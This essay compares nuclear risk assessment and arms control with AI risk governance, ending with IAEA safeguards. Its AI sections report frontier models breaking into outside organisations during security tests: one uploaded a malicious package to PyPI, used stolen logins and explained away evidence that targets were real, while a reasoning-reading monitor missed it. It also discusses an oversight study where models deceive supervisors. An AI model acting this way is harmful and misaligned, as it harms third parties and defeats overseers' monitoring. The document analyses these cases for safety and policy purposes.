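The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their ranking of the two technologies therefore depended on the outcome they were forecasting. The specialists ranked AI first for both outcomes, but different specialists assessed each technology. People who choose to study the dangers of AI are also likely to have been worried about them already.

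Both groups underestimated AI's progress. On average, the superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. This suggests that both groups may have expected powerful AI too late, but it is weak evidence about whether they were right about its effects.

### Tegmark's call to calculate the risk

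In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to stop relying on this kind of guess and calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before building one. He named this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that the work would have stopped if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million.

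In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025), Tegmark and three students had language models play games in which one model tried to deceive or defeat another that was supervising it, and measured how the result changed as the gap in ability grew. They then calculated how well people could keep control by using a chain of AI supervisors, each a little stronger than the last. If the final system was strong enough to win about ten ordinary games in eleven, the chain kept control in 52 per cent of debates but only 9 per cent of war games. Tegmark concluded that the chance of losing control of a superintelligence was above 90 per cent if companies kept racing.

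This argument is more explicit than a survey answer, so a critic can dispute particular steps. The weakest is the assumption that controlling a superintelligence would be like winning one of these games. The Manhattan Project's physicists had a better starting point, because they could calculate from known physics that a burning atmosphere would lose far more energy as radiation than it would gain from fusion. Hans Bethe, who did some of the work, always denied that the answer was a probability. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

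### What incident records can and cannot count

Records of real events avoid some of these problems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, added 233 incidents in 2024, up from 149 in 2023. But journalists don't report every failure, and nobody knows how often people used AI without an incident, so the database can't show how often AI fails. American reactor owners, by contrast, have to report serious events, and the NRC knows how many hours each reactor has run.

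The best records of dangerous behaviour by frontier models come from the companies themselves. People who worried about losing control of AI used to describe a system breaking into computers that nobody meant it to attack. In 2026 this harm became real. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

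Anthropic's most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was looking for a hidden piece of data in what its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

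At first Anthropic blamed the configuration mistake more than the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company made the same argument in a letter to Congress, which it later partly withdrew. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from partway through the incident with stronger hints that it was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

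A person made a mistake in setting up the test, and the model then did something that a careful human tester probably would not have done. The cause was therefore neither a simple equipment fault nor deliberate misuse. An event tree could include both the mistake and the model's behavior, but it would need a figure for how often a model behaves like this, and the counts published so far vary wildly.

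| Source of the count | Runs with harmful actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| British government tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 of 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search, of tests that might have had internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many other kinds of work | 7 of about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

The British figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. The other two rates come from several models, and most of the runs in the widest search gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. An engineer measuring a generator's reliability counts the times it was supposed to start, but it is much less clear which occasions to count for an AI model.

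These break-ins did little damage compared with even a moderate reactor accident. A scale like the nuclear one might still rate them fairly high as near misses, because several safeguards failed or were missing. They are also weak evidence against the fear that the first clear warning about a dangerous AI would be a catastrophe. But a warning is useful only if somebody notices it, and Anthropic did not find its fourth case, which happened in January 2026, until August.

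The incidents also show why nobody can simply multiply the failure rates of AI safeguards together. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the break-ins. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was a simulation. A single fault defeated both the model's own caution and the system watching it, much as one wave flooded nearly all of Fukushima's generators. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors, which act while a model is running, reliably caught the behaviour.

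### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

AI companies now try to combine this sort of evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured somewhat like an event tree, but states its main claims in words instead of frequencies. For instance, it argues that severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if there is such misalignment, existing safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

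A chain of verbal estimates such as "very unlikely" can mean very different things to readers who attach different numbers to the words. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 1 in 20 and think the safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time, which gives a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another might take it as 1 in 1,000 and put the failure rate at 20 per cent, which gives 0.02 per cent. Both could agree with every sentence and still disagree by a factor of 100. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It is hard to tell how large that increase is.

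The same article reports that Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Nuclear plants have had similar lapses. At Three Mile Island, the backup pumps started, but their water couldn't get through because someone had left the valves closed. A risk estimate that assumes a safeguard is working may be too low if nobody has checked that it is switched on.

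METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several parts of Anthropic's reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

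Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers relied on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight", so they had much less evidence than the NRC's staff have when they examine a reactor.

In May, METR had reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that a model would automate research and development and so lead to a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's February models was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not show this. It agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

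By November, the safety margin looked smaller. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again judged that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. They had seen far more private information this time, but readers can't easily check their reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

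The reviews are reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in the summer of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about later models, because an argument that a model can't do much harm no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, make the different criticism that AI companies have no set limit on risk to meet. In safety engineering, people first decide how much risk they will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. An AI company may promise, for example, that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how many deaths that means or how small the chance has to be. They also object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, when a safety case is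 meant to show that a system meets a target already set.

Their example of proper practice is the safety integrity level, a rating for equipment that prevents accidents. At the lowest level, a safety system may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. At the highest, it may fail no more than 1 time in 10,000. If a model's own caution were rated this way, it would not qualify for even the lowest level. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, and Mythos 5 about 80 per cent. The simulation was a particularly difficult test, so these are not the rates for ordinary use.

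The criticism applies to governments too. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into tiers by their use but sets no limit on how often a system in each tier may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West think the limits should come from democratic debate, and cite Starr's view that in a democracy an expert's job ends with estimating the risk. They fear that companies instead use the race with China to justify lower standards, particularly for military AI.

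They are right that a company should not decide by itself how many deaths are acceptable. But their account makes nuclear history sound more democratic than it was. The Atomic Energy Commission hid its worst accident estimates from the public for years. Compton, a physicist, chose the limit of three in a million himself during a secret wartime project. The NRC did not adopt general safety goals until 1986, when the United States already had about 100 power reactors.

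Khlaaf and Myers West think fears of extinction are speculative and want numerical limits for particular uses of AI, such as choosing targets, while Tegmark wants a number for the loss of control itself. Khlaaf and Myers West's request is more practical, because a number is of little use unless somebody can check it. If a regulator set a limit of three in a million for losing control of a superintelligence, no developer could run the million trials needed to show that its system met the limit, and a single failure might be catastrophic.

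Narrower limits would be easier to test. Suppose a regulator required that a model attack an outside system in no more than 1 in 10,000 risky tasks. By the rule used above for nuclear war, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without an attack. Nobody could test a reactor accident that many times, but running an AI model 30,000 times is feasible, though expensive for tasks that take many hours. It is harder to make the trials realistic enough that the model does not treat them as tests, and to include situations nobody has thought of. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

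## What international control of nuclear technology achieved

Governments started trying to control nuclear weapons within a year of Hiroshima, long before anyone could calculate the risk. Their first plan was the most ambitious, and it failed completely. Later, more limited agreements achieved more, although several of the most important have now ended.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on how the world might control atomic energy. Its advisers, under David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory.

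The advisers concluded that inspection alone would not work. If governments kept their own enrichment plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The advisers wanted an international authority to own every dangerous facility, from uranium mines to the plants that made fissile material, and to leave governments only safer work such as small research reactors. Under this plan, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

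President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he proposed that violators should always be punished and that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to prevent this. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first, settle the controls afterwards, and keep the veto.

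Neither order was safe for both countries. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. On 30 December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which had started its first reactor five days before the vote.

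A softer offer would probably have failed too. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, notes in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Some 40 years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb, because Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

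By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, and President Eisenhower made a much smaller offer. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN that December, he proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes Eisenhower's proposal as an attempt to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable, turn public attention away from the bomb and shape the new world order. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in 1954 that reactors all over the world would produce plutonium. He was right, but the Soviet Union still joined the negotiations, and the IAEA opened in 1957.

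The IAEA has lasted because it gave nearly everyone something and required no nuclear power to disarm. Poorer countries joined for the technology, and the superpowers hoped that inspections would come with it. Inspections were limited at first. India and other countries complained that the rules would burden states that imported reactors but not the nuclear powers, and the first safeguards system, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The IAEA's uranium bank never became important either, because the United States preferred to supply its customers directly.

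People still disagree about whether Atoms for Peace made the world safer. Patrick Roberts of RAND argued in 2019 that it did, by preparing the way for inspections and later the NPT. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They could both be right, because the programme spread the means of making a bomb years before it produced serious controls, and India took advantage of the delay.

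### The Partial Test Ban Treaty and fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's 23 crew members died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

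Fallout from nuclear tests was already causing harm, and it reached people far from the test sites. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone as calcium does, passed from grass to cows and then into milk. Starting in 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90 in them.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a complete ban. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 their disagreement came down to how many visits a year foreign inspectors could make to the sites of suspicious tremors, which might have been earthquakes or underground tests. The Americans wanted seven visits and the Soviets offered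 three.

The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect most of these tests from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. More than 100 states joined, but France and China refused. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

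The treaty's terms suggest that public alarm over fallout mattered a great deal. It banned the tests that spread the most fallout but allowed underground tests, which spread little. Of roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, about three-quarters were underground, and most of those came after the treaty. Governments that mainly wanted to end the arms race would probably not have left such a large exception.

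Fear of war explains the timing better. People had worried about fallout since 1954, yet both superpowers resumed testing in 1961. The treaty came ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to reduce the danger of another one. Kennedy told Americans that the treaty would lower tension and free them from the dangers of fallout, and he also hoped it would slow the spread of weapons to other countries.

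Public alarm probably determined which tests the governments gave up, and the fear of war persuaded them to sign. The treaty dealt with the present harm of fallout much better than with the hypothetical harm of nuclear war. Strontium-90 in milk soon fell, while the superpowers went on designing and building weapons. This gives some support to the view that present harms are easier to act on, but it also shows that acting on them can leave the larger danger almost unchanged.

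### The NPT bargain

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He based this on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire them within ten years. Of these, only China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any.

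The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT largely because both feared the world that Kennedy described. Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were doing the same.

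The NPT was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. Robichaud compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence", which marks a boundary but doesn't stop anyone from crossing it. States strengthened it after surprises. India's 1974 nuclear test led to stricter export rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how much of Iraq's secret weapons programme they had missed, and the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access. It applies in about 140 states, all of which accepted it voluntarily.

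Nine states now have nuclear weapons. The five recognised by the NPT have kept theirs, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have also acquired them. North Korea signed the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the number doesn't show how much the treaty achieved, because a state that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by signing. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their finding is useful evidence, though no statistical adjustment can fully account for what a government privately intended.

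Alliances are another explanation for why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could each have built a bomb, but the United States promised to defend them. The Soviet Union kept its allies from having their own. This explanation works less well for neutral Sweden, which had no formal guarantee and gave up its weapons plans in the 1960s after a long domestic argument about cost and usefulness.

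LaRoche and Panda emphasise coercion. In a *Foreign Affairs* passage quoted in Rinaldi's *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* (2026), they point out that South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which they say included a threat to withdraw military support. They also credit Israeli air strikes with ending the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and American and British pressure with ending Libya's.

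South Korea and Taiwan are convincing examples of coercion, but they are also evidence that alliances mattered, because the United States could threaten to remove protection only from countries that had it. Iraq is a weaker example. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which lasted until the 1991 war and the inspections that followed. Coercion was probably decisive in several of the hardest cases, but it can't explain why the great majority of states never tried to build a bomb.

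Robichaud thinks that a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than guarantees, controls or threats. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that cooperation between the superpowers underpinned the whole system. These explanations overlap. Washington and Moscow wrote the treaty together and enforced it on their own allies, and every state that went without nuclear weapons made it easier for its neighbours to do the same.

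### American and Soviet arms limits

The superpowers were much slower to limit their own arsenals. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 around 1986. It is now about 12,000, and the United States and Russia hold nearly nine-tenths of them.

| Agreement | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it for years afterwards |
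| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Restricted missile defences to two sites each, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Capped launchers and bombers | Never came into force; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

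SALT I did not stop the arsenals from growing, because it froze launchers but not warheads, and each side put several warheads on a single missile. The large reductions came only as the Cold War ended, and some were made without a treaty. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no agreed inspections. Better relations therefore explain much of the reduction, though START I made the long-range cuts predictable and let each side check the other's.

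New START began to fail well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. It later offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired. Russia and China complained at a UN conference in spring 2026 that Washington had not taken the chance to negotiate a successor, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

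No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. According to Rinaldi, China has tripled its arsenal this decade. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three countries want to deploy more long-range weapons.

### What inspectors could and could not do in Iran

The case of Iran, a member of the NPT, has tested almost every part of the system. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors investigated and found that the country had broken its safeguards agreement, and in 2006 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Akash Wasil stresses that the IAEA can't punish anyone. It inspects, reports and recommends, and governments decide on any penalties.

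In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted extensive inspections and strict limits on its nuclear programme, and other states lifted sanctions. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other states would have time to respond if it broke the deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, which inspectors recorded in detail. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA considered potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to the news agency JNS.

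That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, observed at the time that the bombing was happening even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they could not determine whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about this.

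Under the 2015 deal, a party that accused Iran of breaking the agreement could bring back the earlier UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. This was an unusual limit on the veto, similar to the one Baruch had wanted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by saying it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The procedure made it possible to punish Iran but did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

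A second war began on 28 February 2026 and did more damage to nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board again reported Iran to the Security Council, this time for failing to cooperate with a long investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. The board's vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against. The referral adds no sanctions by itself, and Russia or China could veto new ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*.

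By 19 November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous three months, and that Iran had not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA was also worried about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025, but the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

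Before the bombing, the IAEA could state the size of Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. A year and a half later, nobody outside Iran could say publicly where the stockpile was. The attacks slowed the programme by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left other countries knowing much less about it.

### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

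Iran was also the main reason the NPT's members failed to agree at their latest five-yearly review, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to improve future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

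The older dispute over disarmament also continued. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) points out that the conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

Viet called a third failed review in a row "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong, since the treaty remains in force whether or not its members agree on a final document. But many states joined on the understanding that the nuclear powers would disarm, and those powers have now refused to make specific promises to do so, just as their last arms treaty has expired.

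### Lessons for AI

Scholars who look for lessons in this history have to deal with two large differences between nuclear technology and AI. Private companies lead AI development, and AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima.

AI's lack of a Hiroshima may matter less than often assumed. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people who built the nuclear order doubted that they could stop it, and the IAEA took more than a decade to create. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima, while the shock was still recent. The agreements that worked often followed smaller events, such as the fallout from Bikini or India's test. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, finds this encouraging because weak rules can be strengthened after each warning. But strengthening the nuclear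 rules took about three decades, which is probably too slow for AI. Governments also knew from Hiroshima what the smaller warnings might lead to, whereas they still disagree about the worst that AI could do.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that a dangerous technology can lead to broad support for radical plans, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. This could happen with AI whether or not there is an event like Hiroshima, because a government risks little by endorsing a plan it expects its rival to refuse. They also found that technical experts can be very influential if they understand politics. This may be harder to repeat in AI because many of the leading experts work for the companies that an agreement would restrict, whereas Lilienthal's advisers were designing controls for a government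 programme.

Private ownership of AI laboratories is an even bigger obstacle to a new Baruch Plan. Truman could offer to hand over the American nuclear programme because the government owned it, but a president could not offer OpenAI's laboratories without first getting a law passed or buying them. Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to a treaty like the NPT, which binds governments, who then make their own companies comply. Private firms have sold reactors under these rules for decades.

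Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND have examined how lessons from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could apply to AI. The treaty's central exchange would be difficult to copy. States agreed not to acquire bombs and received help with reactors, which are different products. In AI, a state that agreed not to build frontier models would probably want access to frontier models in return. American or Chinese companies could sell that access, but the buyer would depend on a foreign supplier that could cut it off.

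Toby Ord's warning that secrecy does not preserve a lead for long also applies to diplomacy. American intelligence estimated in 1949 that the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came within months. The advantage Baruch was bargaining with lasted only four years. A government that hoped to trade its lead in AI for an agreement would probably have less time, and the lead would belong to companies with their own reasons for keeping it.

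Wasil concludes that governments should not expect any AI agreement to last forever, because countries' willingness to comply rises and falls. The aim should be to gain enough time for research on controlling advanced systems. Wasil suggests that an international laboratory might last 10, 30 or 50 years. The Iran deal is a much less hopeful precedent, because the United States left it after little more than two years. Companies also lead AI development, and those losing money under an agreement would press their governments to leave it.

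In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND suggests a nuclear-style system only for AI that could do serious and widespread harm, needs large resources and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. That might cover frontier models for now, but it would not cover a small model that anyone can download, even a dangerous one.

If LaRoche and Panda are right about coercion, the history of non-proliferation is a poor guide to restraining the leaders in AI. The United States could pressure South Korea and Taiwan because they depended on it. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the Security Council, so nobody could pressure either country that way. The American and Soviet arms limits are a closer precedent. No outside party enforced them, and they worked only while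 both governments wanted them.

Rinaldi suggests a more modest step that the United States could take alone, which is to be as open about frontier AI as it has been about its nuclear weapons. It has published figures on its stockpile, and Panda told Rinaldi that other countries notice and often copy what it does with nuclear weapons. Unlike warhead counts, which the Pentagon already has, much of the important information about frontier models belongs to companies, so Washington would first have to require them to disclose it.

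## Whether limits on AI could be verified as nuclear limits are

Nuclear verification has two main kinds, and writers on AI often borrow from both at once. Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons issues, explained the difference in September 2026. IAEA inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, governments check that other governments keep to agreed limits, such as a maximum number of missiles.

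Limits on AI could need both international inspections and direct checks between rival countries. If a country promised to license large training runs, inspectors would have to check what its companies were doing, much as the IAEA checks nuclear facilities. If the United States and China agreed to cap their most advanced models, each would want to verify the other's compliance itself. Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

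### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that a government has to tell the IAEA about every site that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines and mills and some waste sites. It also has to supply the design of each site. Inspectors compare the plans with the actual building, partly to look for hidden rooms. (Iran has refused to show them either the plans or the inside of one enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).)

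The next step is accounting for the material. Each site records how much arrives, leaves and remains, and the government reports these figures to the IAEA. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the books never balance exactly, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. A government could try to hide a slow theft within that discrepancy.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. If a seal is unbroken and the recording shows that nobody opened the store, the last count is still valid. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives cameras above used fuel and seals on reactor parts as examples. In 2025 the IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in place and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

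Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They made nearly 3,000 visits and other field checks in 2025. If they find a discrepancy, they ask the government to explain it and may measure again.

Finally, the IAEA reports. In October 2025 the IAEA said it had reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states.

### The significant quantity

Inspectors need to know what amount of missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It also gives estimates of how long a well-prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

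| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | The same amounts | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The uranium figures refer only to uranium-235. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of that isotope, or a little over ten significant quantities.

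These amounts and times determine how often inspectors visit. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, which is longer than the 7 to 10 days a government would need to make weapon components if it had the uranium in metal form.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms instead of the IAEA's 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and Moore thinks the agency is too short of money to treat the change as an ordinary technical decision. Some critics cited by Baker think a bomb could need as little as an eighth of the official amounts.

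Inspectors can check a sample of containers rather than measure every one. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A government could take 8 kilograms by emptying four cans, or by removing 40 grams from each of 200. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four empty cans, inspectors would have to check about 440, but they could do so by quickly weighing them. For the same chance of finding one of the 200 cans with a little missing, they would have to check only 11, but with instruments precise enough to detect a 2 per cent loss. The IAEA combines quick checks of many containers with precise checks of a few.

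The system has a good record at the sites it covers. Baker found no case of a government trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb usually built secret facilities instead, and Iraq put some of its own next to buildings that inspectors were visiting. The IAEA now has wider access in many countries, but it still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. An AI inspectorate would probably have the same weakness, and would learn much more from evidence of hidden data centres than from the ones it knew about.

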